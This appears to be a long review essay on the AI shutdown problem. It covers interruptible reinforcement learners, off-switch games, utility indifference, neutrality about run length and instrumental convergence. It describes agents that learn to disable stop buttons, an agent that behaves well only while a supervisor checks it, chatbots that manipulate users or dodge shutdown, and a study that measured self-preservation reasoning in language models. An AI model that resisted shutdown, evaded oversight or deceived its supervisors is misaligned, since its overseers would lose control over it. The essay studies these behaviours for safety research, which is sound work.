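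The number of states matters because Q-learning keeps a separate entry for each state and needs to visit each one many times. A robot with a camera hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice, so in practice a neural network estimates values by generalising from similar images, and the proof no longer applies. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a network may fit too closely to the states into which interruptions push the agent. Extra visits to those states do no harm in a table, but in a network they can shift the estimates for other states. The researchers suggest training more often on experience from long after the last interruption. Rainbow's success is encouraging, but it shows only that a network can behave as the theory predicts in a world of at most a hundred cells, which is far simpler than a camera's images.

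The agent also has to keep exploring, and exploration can be dangerous. In another of the DeepMind gridworlds, a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, which would break it. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to do this, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times first, even though the environment supplied the distance to the water at every step. A real operator would press the stop button at the water's edge and want it to work every time. But the theorem holds only if some of those presses fail, and that is where a failure would do the most damage. Langlois and Everitt add that even an agent that sometimes picks random actions may not explore enough if something else can change its actions before it carries them out.

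Even when all this holds, the guarantee applies only in the limit. It puts no bound on how long an agent may avoid its stop button before it learns not to. The proof also requires the learning rate to shrink over time, so that later experience changes the estimates less and less. This is a poor fit for the case that interested Orseau and Armstrong most, an agent that keeps adapting to a changing world, because such an agent must keep learning at a reasonable speed. Langlois and Everitt used a fixed learning rate when they trained agents in the off-switch world for 100 million steps. In some runs, agents trained with Virtual Sarsa, which should ignore interruptions in theory, switched back and forth between leaving the interruption alone and disabling it.

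### When the reward is wrong

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have written the correct reward function. If the function is wrong, an interruption may be the only sign that the agent is doing something wrong, and a safely interruptible agent learns nothing from it.

In a small game built by Langlois and Everitt, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the other one. In the simulation, doing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent starts the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

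They trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same behaviour every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
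| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task properly | Exploits | 2.7 |

Evolution strategies try many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward. Here they produced an agent that behaves well while the supervisor is checking and cheats afterwards. Q-learning produced an agent that cheats openly and gets stopped nearly every time, without ever changing its behaviour. Langlois and Everitt argue that this is the better outcome despite the low reward, because the supervisor can see from the interruptions that the reward function needs fixing. The interruptions only help if someone notices the pattern and corrects the reward function, and if every stop arrives in time.

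### A button that nobody maintains

The theorems also assume that the interruption channel works, and the mathematics leaves out any action that could damage it.

A safely interruptible agent has no reason to break its stop button or to protect it. Rainbow left the disabling button alone because the detour would have lost it points. If the button had been on the shortest route, Rainbow would presumably have walked over it. Similarly, if the cable to the warehouse robot's radio receiver lies across a doorway and driving over it saves two seconds, the robot's estimates include the time saved but not the loss of the receiver.

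Leike and colleagues suggest using the reward to teach an agent that disabling a stop is bad. This would give the robot a reason to go around the cable, if it recognised the cable as part of a stop. But the stop then becomes part of the task again, so the designers have to get the reward right. The other approach is to put the mechanism out of the agent's reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms with system-level privileges, outside the agent's reasoning loop.

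### The whisky problem

An agent that ignores changes to its actions will also ignore changes it should avoid. In the whisky and gold environment, an agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky for another 5, but from then on 90% of its actions are random, and it takes much longer to reach the gold.

Rainbow drinks the whisky because it estimates the value of each action as if it will act as well as possible from the next step on, so the whisky seems to add 5 points on the way to the gold. When Leike and colleagues replaced Rainbow's update rule with Sarsa's, the agent learned to walk around the whisky, because Sarsa's estimates reflect how badly the agent actually behaves after drinking.

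Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms on the off switch and on a smaller version of the whisky world, and none did the right thing in both. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

A designer can handle both interruptions and the whisky correctly by choosing which action the software records. For an interruption, it should record the action the agent carried out, as Rainbow's software did. For the whisky, it should record the action the agent chose. The agent then learns that "right" often takes it somewhere else after a drink, and that drinking is therefore a bad idea.

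But someone has to decide in advance which changes the agent should learn from and which it shouldn't. A warehouse robot should clearly learn from a worn motor but not from a person pressing the stop button. It's less clear whether it should learn from a person repeatedly correcting its steering because the motor is worn.

### Policy gradients and language models

Later evidence suggests that the policy-search methods Orseau and Armstrong left open need deliberate work to become safely interruptible. A2C and the evolution strategies both used the button. Langlois and Everitt explain that a method that compares policies only by total reward will favour those that earn more under the interruptions, including policies that avoid places where interruptions happen or actions that trigger them.

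The question matters more now than it did in 2016, because developers train language models with policy gradients. The model produces many answers. A person, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a model is working on a long programming task, and a stop halfway through leaves it with a low score. If the model happens to prevent the stop in some attempts, those attempts would score better, and training would reinforce them.

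This can happen only if interruptions occur during training and the model can affect them. In much of today's training, neither is true. The model solves mathematics or coding problems, a program checks the answers, and nobody interrupts the process. The mechanism in the 2016 paper then doesn't apply, although training for reward might still make a model more inclined to preserve itself for other reasons.

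Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such a tendency in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers have released many intermediate versions. They gave 16 versions the same 76 test scenarios and had another model judge whether each response contained certain kinds of reasoning, such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of responses that did was 25% before any preference training or reinforcement learning. It rose to 38% after preference training and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% in the final version.

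The fall is more convincing than the peak. Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning had started, and the versions at steps 175 and 275 scored only 34% and 38%. A second judge agreed with the first on 55% of the responses at the peak, but on 88% at the end. A larger model in the same family also ended lower than it began, at 22% against 36%. One possible problem is that the researchers cut every response off at 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), so a version that reasons at greater length might not get as far. The fall is still some evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more self-preservation. It doesn't show whether a language model would learn to avoid interruptions if people interrupted it during training.

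Changing the reward may be easier than changing the learning rule. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes neural-network agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in gridworlds with a reward designed to make them neutral about how long they run.

The other case that Orseau and Armstrong left open is interruptions that people announce in advance, like the robot's nightly maintenance. A language model can read a message saying that a stop is coming, but it may not handle the message well. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that current reasoning models can behave unpredictably when interrupted, and sometimes give wrong answers with high confidence. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to test this by adding shutdown requests at different points in recordings of models at work.

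### Several learners at once

When several agents learn side by side, interrupting one of them changes what the others learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam is in the front car and Bob is in the one behind, which can't overtake. The cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is right behind him.

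Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because it loses less reward from the penalty for being too close than from Adam's braking. Adam's brakes still work, but when there is snow on the road and he needs to slow down, he will be afraid to use them. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not help, because Bob never interrupts his own car, and his car treats Adam's braking as part of the traffic.

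The 2016 definition compares an agent's policy with the best possible one. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and learning may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a different standard, called dynamic safe interruptibility. It requires that the agents can still try everything infinitely often as θ rises to 1, and that the probability of each possible update, given the current estimates, state and action, does not depend on θ.

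They use a simple game to show how Q-learning can fail this test. Imagine two robots carrying a long crate through one of two doors. They earn 1 if they choose the same door and 0 if they don't. The second robot currently prefers the right-hand door, and people keep interrupting it in a way that also sends it to the right. If the first robot tries the left-hand door, it earns 1 only if the second robot escapes the interruption, experiments, and happens to pick the left:

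chance of success = (1 − θ) × ε/2

With ε = 0.1, this is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. The interruptions therefore make the left-hand door look ten times worse to the robot, even though nobody has sent it near the right-hand door.

The problem goes away if each robot also records what its partner did. Going left then earns 1 if the partner also went left and 0 if the partner went right, however often people interrupt. But the table grows quickly as robots are added. Ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or just over a million, combinations of actions in every state.

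For agents that record only their own actions, the researchers propose sending every agent a signal after each step to indicate whether any of them was interrupted. If so, they all discard that step. Bob's car would then ignore the moments when Adam brakes and learn from the rest that tailgating only reduces its reward.

Deleting the robot's wet trips was a mistake because the rain that triggered the stops also ruined the boxes. El Mhamdi and colleagues rule out such a link by assuming that, for a given state and set of actions, the chance of an interruption does not depend on how the step turns out. After the agents discard the interrupted steps, the remaining ones then show each result as often as it would occur without interruptions. If people interrupted the agents whenever a step was about to take them to a particular place, agents that discarded those steps would conclude that nobody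 can get there.

Their standard protects each update but not the behaviour the agents finally learn, because interruptions can still make them practise some actions more than others. If the two doors are equally good, for example, frequent interruptions towards the right could lead the robots to settle on the right-hand door.

### Continuing in a simulation

In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), Riedl and Harrison proposed hiding the interruption from the agent. When someone presses the button, the robot's software disconnects the learner from the real sensors and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same place. The learner keeps doing its task and collecting reward there while a person steers the real robot to safety.

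Hiding the button would not be enough. If an agent that has never seen a button happens to lock a door and keep the operator out, it will still find that its trials last longer and earn more reward.

Reconnecting the learner to the real robot is the difficult part. If the software did this immediately, the robot would suddenly be far from its work and would lose reward while it walked back. Riedl and Harrison therefore first have a non-learning copy of the agent drive the real robot back while the original stays in the simulation. When the robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever seen, the software deletes the copy and reconnects the original.

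They tested the idea in a gridworld where the agent earns 10 points for each step at its workplace and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around and sometimes presses the button, after which the agent moves away from its workplace in a random direction. Each agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

| Condition | Reward in a trial | Does the agent disable the button? |
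|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Ordinary button during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Simulation, two-stage return | 9,967 | No |
| Simulation, immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The reward in the fourth row includes what the agent earned in the simulation. The real robot was away from its workplace for 263 steps, so its actual work would have been worth only about 7,100 points. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being away from work, the agent with the immediate return learned to disable the button every time. The agent with the two-stage return still left it alone.

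All of these agents used Q-learning, and the one with the ordinary button still learned to disable it. This doesn't contradict the 2016 theorem. As Riedl and Harrison describe the experiment, the interruption happens to the robot, as in the original warehouse story, and the learner does not record the person's steering as its own actions.

A real warehouse is harder to copy exactly in simulation than a gridworld. If the task is harder in the simulation than in the real world, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, to seek it out. The method also depends on the agent being unable to see or change the software that switches its sensors to the simulation. Riedl and Harrison say they can offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own code.

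## Can a system be designed to accept being stopped?

A Q-learning agent doesn't learn to resist its stop button because its learning rule doesn't take interruptions into account, but a more capable agent might read about the button in a manual and plan to avoid being stopped. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that would give an agent no reason to interfere with its stop button, even if it fully understood what the button does.

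*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) calls Q-learning's approach "ignorance". Designers can also adjust the reward so that the agent is indifferent to being stopped, or leave the agent uncertain about its reward so that it can learn from the person who can stop it. A newer proposal is to train agents to be neutral about how long they run.

### Paying the agent for a stop

Suppose the warehouse robot would earn 40 more points today if it kept working and 0 if someone stopped it. If the chance of a stop is 50%, its expected gain is 20 points. If it blocks the control room door with a pallet, the chance of a stop falls to 10% and its expected gain rises to 36 points.

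The robot could be given bonus points when someone stops it, but a fixed bonus is almost certain to be the wrong size. If the bonus is 30 points, the robot still scores higher by blocking the door (39 against 35). If it is 50, the robot scores higher by stopping than by working, so it has a reason to press the button itself. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a large bonus leads even a system with the correct goal to shut down, which makes it useless.

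In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed a payment that adjusts itself, and Nate Soares and colleagues analysed the idea in 2015. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out the calculation:

compensation = (expected reward if nobody presses) − (expected reward if somebody does)

Both terms take into account what the agent has done so far. For the robot, the compensation is 40 − 0 = 40. If p is the chance of a press, the robot can expect

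p × 40 + (1 − p) × 40 = 40

The chance of a press no longer affects how much the robot can expect to earn, so it gains nothing by blocking the door or pressing the button. If it finds a faster route and can now expect 45, the compensation also rises to 45, so it still has a reason to work well. A separate penalty for continuing after a press gives it a reason to obey.

This agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it has no incentive to keep the button working. If the cable to the stop receiver is fraying, for example, repairing it might take time in which the robot could otherwise earn one point. The cable makes no difference when nobody presses the button, and that is the only case the robot plans for. It expects 40 points without the repair and 39 with it, so it leaves the cable alone. If it could use the copper for something worth a point, it would strip the cable out.

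Carey makes the same point with a simple version of the scheme, in which the agent can take a detour around its button. The agent goes past the button, where people can stop it, if the detour would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if the detour would leave it slightly better off. The designers would have to know in advance which case applies.

Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and to make sure that any new agents it creates accept shutdown. A robot that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to do either. It might hand half its boxes to a second robot that has no stop button, if that got the work done sooner.

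Designers might try to keep the agent exactly indifferent at every moment, whatever it does about the button. Carey objects that the agent's reward would then often not determine what it does. Designers could let a person break the ties, but the person would have to decide every time an action could change the chance of a shutdown, which would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system.

Jessica Taylor suggested a better version in 2016. The robot plans for two imagined days, one with a button press and one without, and gives them weights that its own actions can't change, so it still gains nothing by blocking the door. But if it loses 100 points for running on after a press, it will repair the cable now, because the repair loses it 1 point on each day and avoids losing 100 on the day of the press. For the same reason, it would not hand work to a robot that nobody can stop.

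Carey and Everitt point out that this agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed. If a box starts to smoulder where the cameras can't see it, the robot gains nothing by telling the operator, because its plan treats the chance of a button press as fixed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

### Leaving the agent unsure of its goal

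Indifference cancels out the effect of pressing the stop button, although the person who pressed it probably had a reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed an agent that is designed to do what is best for a particular person but is uncertain what that is, so it treats the press as evidence.

Suppose the warehouse robot finds a stack of unlabelled boxes and considers taking them to the crusher. There is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case crushing them is worth +10 to the owner, and a 40% chance that she wants them, in which case crushing them is worth −10. The robot can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the owner to either let it continue or switch it off.

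| The robot's choice | If the boxes are rubbish | If she wants them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the boxes | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an owner who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to an owner who errs 20% of the time | +8 | −2 | 4 |

The robot does best by deferring to an owner who never errs, because she lets it clear the boxes when that is the right thing to do and switches it off when it isn't. The robot wants what she wants, so it also benefits from being stopped in the second case. Disabling the switch would cut its expected score from 6 to 2.

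Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, the robot never does worse by deferring than by acting or switching itself off. It does better by deferring whenever it thinks its action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent's decisions worse on average.

Use of the switch has to depend on what the person wants. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, whatever was in the boxes, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is less than the 2 from going ahead. Such a robot would therefore protect itself against lightning but not against its owner. The compensated robot, by contrast, is indifferent to being stopped, whatever the cause.

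People do make mistakes, however. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not the boxes are rubbish. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth the same 2 points as going ahead when the owner errs 40% of the time (e = 0.4). The robot would also be wrong 40% of the time if it cleared the boxes without asking, so it should defer as long as the owner errs less often than that. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the same rule applies at any level of confidence. A robot that is 90% sure should defer only if the owner errs less than 10% of the time, and one that is 99% sure only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

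People sometimes wouldn't want a system to accept being stopped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can work out the right action better than the toddler can, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. They also model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With one setting of their formula, a person would misjudge an action worth 1 point 45% of the time but an action worth 10 points only 12% of the time.

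But a robot that is completely sure of its goal will defer only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person with limited rationality who sends the robot signals about her preferences, and similarly finds that a robot without any uncertainty disables its switch. Designers who want a robot to accept being stopped should therefore avoid learning methods that don't represent uncertainty.

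The robot also needs the owner less if it can get the information elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* highlights this condition, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already raised. Suppose a delivery log shows which boxes are rubbish. A robot that disables its switch, reads the log and then decides can expect 6 points, as much as it would get by deferring to a perfect owner and more than by deferring to one who makes mistakes.

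### When the agent is confident or mistaken

Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small amount of human error can be enough to end deference. In one example, a software assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure she would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. The bookings she would like are worth 45 on average, so if her answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, only 0.5 more than booking without asking.

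Now suppose that her answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she doesn't know her own mind. The bookings she would dislike are worth −5 on average, so asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2%. If Rob instead thought the booking was worth between −40 and 60, the same calculation would allow an error rate of up to about 31%.

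Rob could still listen to Alice and then overrule her. With an error rate of 2%, a "no" from Alice leaves a 16% chance that she would like the hotel. Booking it gains 45 points if she would like it and loses 5 if she wouldn't, so Rob expects to gain almost 3 points by booking anyway. Neth therefore separates learning from deferring, since an agent can value what a person tells it without letting that person decide.

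Neth accepts that an agent with good reason to distrust an answer shouldn't follow it, provided its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify a person's preferences correctly, because the agent would defer whenever it got them wrong. Once answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to specify.

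Neth also doubts that a capable agent will always want to learn. The theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximizes its expected score and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid information that might mislead it. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for errors in its own updating. Neth argues that proving an agent will defer requires strong assumptions that real systems may not satisfy, and that weaker assumptions, which cover more systems, don't support the proof.

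Carey's objection concerns an agent with a programming error. In his example, a plan is worth 2 if the person doesn't mind a certain side effect and −50 if she does, and the two cases are equally likely. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one system out of ten, a programmer has accidentally reversed a sign, so the system calculates the plan's value as 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50.

Both numbers are higher than the value of the alternative, so the faulty system carries out the plan whatever the person tells it. It assumes that she makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, and it can only interpret a shutdown order as one of those mistakes. The person minds the side effect in 5% of all cases. These cases lose 50 points each, which lowers the average over all cases by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. The remaining cases gain at most 2 points each, so it would be better not to run the system at all.

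A stop that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement does much better here. If the designers hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the person can first ask for the safe alternative and then stop the system if it starts on the plan. A sound system earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The faulty system can defeat this arrangement only by finding a way around the button.

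I find Carey's objection more serious than the arithmetic of human error, because it concerns the situation that stop buttons are for.

### Tracing the agent's incentives in a diagram

These designs try to change what an agent gains by influencing its stop signal. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, a study from DeepMind and two universities, offer a way to check for such a gain before anyone builds the agent. One draws a causal influence diagram, in which each arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For the warehouse robot, part of it looks like this:

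robot's decision → operator presses the button → robot stops → reward

The researchers define an "instrumental control incentive" by a thought experiment in which the robot's decision can affect only whether the operator presses the button. If the decision could still change the robot's expected reward, the robot has an incentive to control the press. Blocking the door raised the expected reward from 20 to 36 points entirely by affecting whether the operator pressed the button, so the robot had this incentive.

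They prove that, whatever the numbers are, such an incentive can exist only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the thing in question, to the reward. If there is such a path, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual numbers might not.

The designers could cut the path either by putting the button and the operator where the robot can't affect them, which removes the first arrow, or by making the reward independent of the press.

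Everitt and colleagues illustrate the second option with a system that recommends posts to a user and earns reward for clicks. It can get more clicks by changing the user's opinions, for example by showing posts that stir up strong emotions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions has no effect on the reward. This works only if the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked on if their opinions had not changed. Similarly, a robot could earn the reward that a model predicts for a day without interruptions.

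Designers also want the agent to react to the stop signal. Everitt and colleagues call an incentive to do so a "response incentive", and it requires a path from the signal to the agent's decision that carries information useful for earning reward. A good design would therefore give the agent a reason to react to the signal without giving it a reason to influence whether the signal is sent.

The method does not show how strong an incentive is, and it depends on the diagram being right. If the designers forget that a robot's speed affects how closely the operator watches it, the diagram will be missing a path. The test also wouldn't flag a robot that drives over its stop cable to save two seconds, because that robot isn't trying to control the button.

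### What keeps a person in control

Carey and Everitt use the same kind of diagram to ask what an agent must do for its shutdown button to keep people in control. Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to keep its user talking for as long as possible. It could steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave, or open a new window when the user tries to close the old one. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

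- **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the person asks it to, along with any other agents that it has created. This must hold even for requests that the person would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** the agent makes sure that the person asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down does not leave the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level that counts as 0.

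The chatbot with the new window fails the first condition, and one that misleads its user about what it is doing fails the second. A system that makes itself indispensable fails the third. If a hospital can't treat patients without its scheduling system, even an attentive manager may never ask for a shutdown, however badly the system behaves.

Carey and Everitt prove from these conditions that the agent does not harm the person on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks for a shutdown and the agent obeys. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, which is worth at least 0 by the caution condition.

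An agent can also serve a person's interests without leaving her in control. Suppose a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user said, so that it shuts down exactly when it should. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would still do the opposite of every instruction. Carey and Everitt call a system that stops when it should "shutdown aligned", and they show that this does not guarantee that a person can change the system's behavior by changing her mind. An obedient system and a vigilant person do guarantee it, provided that changing her mind doesn't make her less attentive.

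Their definition still permits some manipulation. They imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue, because the benefits outweigh the harm.

Carey and Everitt apply the definition to existing designs and find that compensation, Taylor's version of it, and uncertainty about the goal all need strong extra assumptions. For compensation, the assumption is that an agent that plans as if nobody will press the button also happens to keep the person well informed and remains able to stop.

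Carey and Everitt then propose to impose the three conditions directly, so that the agent earns as much reward as it can without breaking any of them. This works by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person. If the designers could specify that exactly, they could build an agent that pursues it and would have much less need of a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt admit this and suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the person, tools that detect lying, and penalties for effects that are hard to reverse. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with certainty.

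### Not minding how long the run lasts

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, observes that an agent usually resists shutdown to get a longer run. An agent with no preference between longer and shorter runs would lack that motive, but it could still prefer a good run to a bad one of the same length.

Thornley treats a preference as a pattern of choice. On this view, an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random. Thornley's *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reported a first test with simple agents in a gridworld. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to neural networks and language models.

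In one of Cullen and colleagues' worlds, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it moves onto a button that gives it a third. It can reach a coin worth 2 without the extra step and a coin worth 4 with it. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always presses the button. The researchers want an agent that presses it half of the time and takes the best coin it can reach either way.

They measure neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choices:

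neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

The sum runs over the available lengths. With two lengths, an agent that chooses each length half the time scores −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1. One that chooses the long run 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses it scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In the example, taking the coin worth 2 in a short run and the coin worth 4 in a long run both count as 100%.

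To train such agents, Cullen and colleagues have them play the same world many times in a row without any memory of earlier attempts. The reward for a coin is

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of the coin / most that the agent could collect in a run of that length)

Here λ is 0.9, i is the number of the attempt, k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length. Suppose it chose the long run in its first two attempts. On the third, another long run has an exponent of 2 − 1 = 1, so the best coin earns a reward of 0.9. A short run has an exponent of 0 − 1 = −1, so the reward is 1.11. By the 32nd attempt, an agent that had always chosen the long run would get only about 0.2.

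An agent with a memory could alternate between the lengths, but one without a memory does best by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues had already proved that any policy that maximizes reward under this scheme is fully neutral and fully useful. Dividing by the largest possible total removes the long run's advantage, since its coin worth 4 now counts the same as the short run's coin worth 2.

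Cullen and colleagues trained networks on 976 small gridworlds and tested them on 200 that were not variants of any training world. They used two common policy-gradient methods, PPO and A2C.

| | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

An agent with two available lengths would score 0.75 on neutrality if it chose one of them about 79% of the time, so the gridworld agents may still have leaned noticeably towards one length. They scored higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, by 11% with PPO and 18% with A2C. The researchers suspect that random choices kept the networks from fitting too closely to the training worlds. The language model read a description of a similar world and picked one of five courses of action, which is much easier than finding a route.

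Choosing at random between a long and a short run does not by itself make this agent accept shutdown, since it still presses the delay button half of the time. Thornley's argument for safety concerns less predictable settings, where an action only changes the chances of a long or a short run. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it could not affect those chances. Cullen and colleagues compare this agent to a person who is certain that nothing they do will change their risk of dying at any moment.

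Suppose a robot can earn 10 points in a short run and 40 in a long one, and each is equally likely. Blocking the control room door loses the robot 1 point but raises the chance of a long run to 90%. An ordinary agent compares an expected score of 25 with 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 39 = 36 and blocks the door. The neutral agent keeps the chances fixed at one half, so it compares 25 with 24 and doesn't block the door.

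Cullen and colleagues tested something close to this in language models by letting them give something up to influence when they would shut down. According to the online summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, this was the most likely choice in more than half of the prompts, and afterwards in almost none. This is a large change in a situation that was not part of their training. But a fully neutral model should never make this choice, and the trained models still made it about a quarter of the time.

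### The price of neutrality

David Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that longer runs are often better because the agent can do more good in them. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they would be richer if they hadn't paid their taxes. That person overlooks that paying taxes makes jail less likely. Similarly, the neutral agent makes the best of each possible run length but ignores its power to change the length.

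In the world with two coins, the neutral agent collects 3 points on average and the ordinary agent 4. If the coin in the longer run were worth 100, the neutral agent would still press the button only half the time and would average 51. Thorstad concludes that the loss can be arbitrarily large. That is true in points, but with two equally likely lengths the agent never loses more than half of what it could have earned. With ten lengths, only one of them worth much, it could lose up to 90%.

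The usefulness score does not reflect this drawback, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same run length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but they write that an agent could score well on it only by reliably choosing the longer run. Such an agent would have the preference they are trying to remove and would be liable to resist shutdown. They therefore accept the drawback in the gridworlds and rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the wider world, where they would rarely choose the length of a run directly.

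How much this limits an agent in practice depends on how often the agent has to keep itself running to do its job. A neutral robot can sort boxes as well as any other. But if a flat battery counts as the end of a run, the robot has no reason to plug itself in at night, so someone has to plug it in or give it a separate reason to do so. Thorstad calls losses of this kind a "safety tax" and thinks designers should first establish how likely their systems are to resist shutdown without neutrality.

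## Why might a capable system prevent its own shutdown?

Thorstad's safety tax is justified only if capable systems are likely to resist shutdown. Several researchers have argued that they are, for reasons other than a fear of death. They say an agent "wants" something if it acts as though it does. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which acts as though it wants to checkmate its opponent.

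### Staying on as a means to an end

At a conference in March 2008, Stephen Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless it was designed very carefully. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains why. The robot values winning games and can't win while it is off, so it rates actions that let people turn it off as very poor and tries to avoid them. In *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro addresses the common reassurance that people can always unplug a robot. The chess robot has a reason to prevent that too, and a score based only on winning chess games includes no penalty for harming the person who tries to unplug it.

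In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Designers may therefore be able to counteract them, and the designs based on indifference, uncertainty and neutrality try to do so.

In 2012, Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis, instrumental convergence. Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and gaining better technology and more resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the case for survival more simply: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

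Survival doesn't help with every goal, however. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the task may be complete, or another system may be ready to take over. If the warehouse robot is stopped with 40 points' worth of boxes left to sort, it loses 40 points, but it loses nothing if it has already sorted them all. It also loses almost nothing if a second robot will take over within a minute, provided that its goal is to have the boxes sorted and not to sort them itself.

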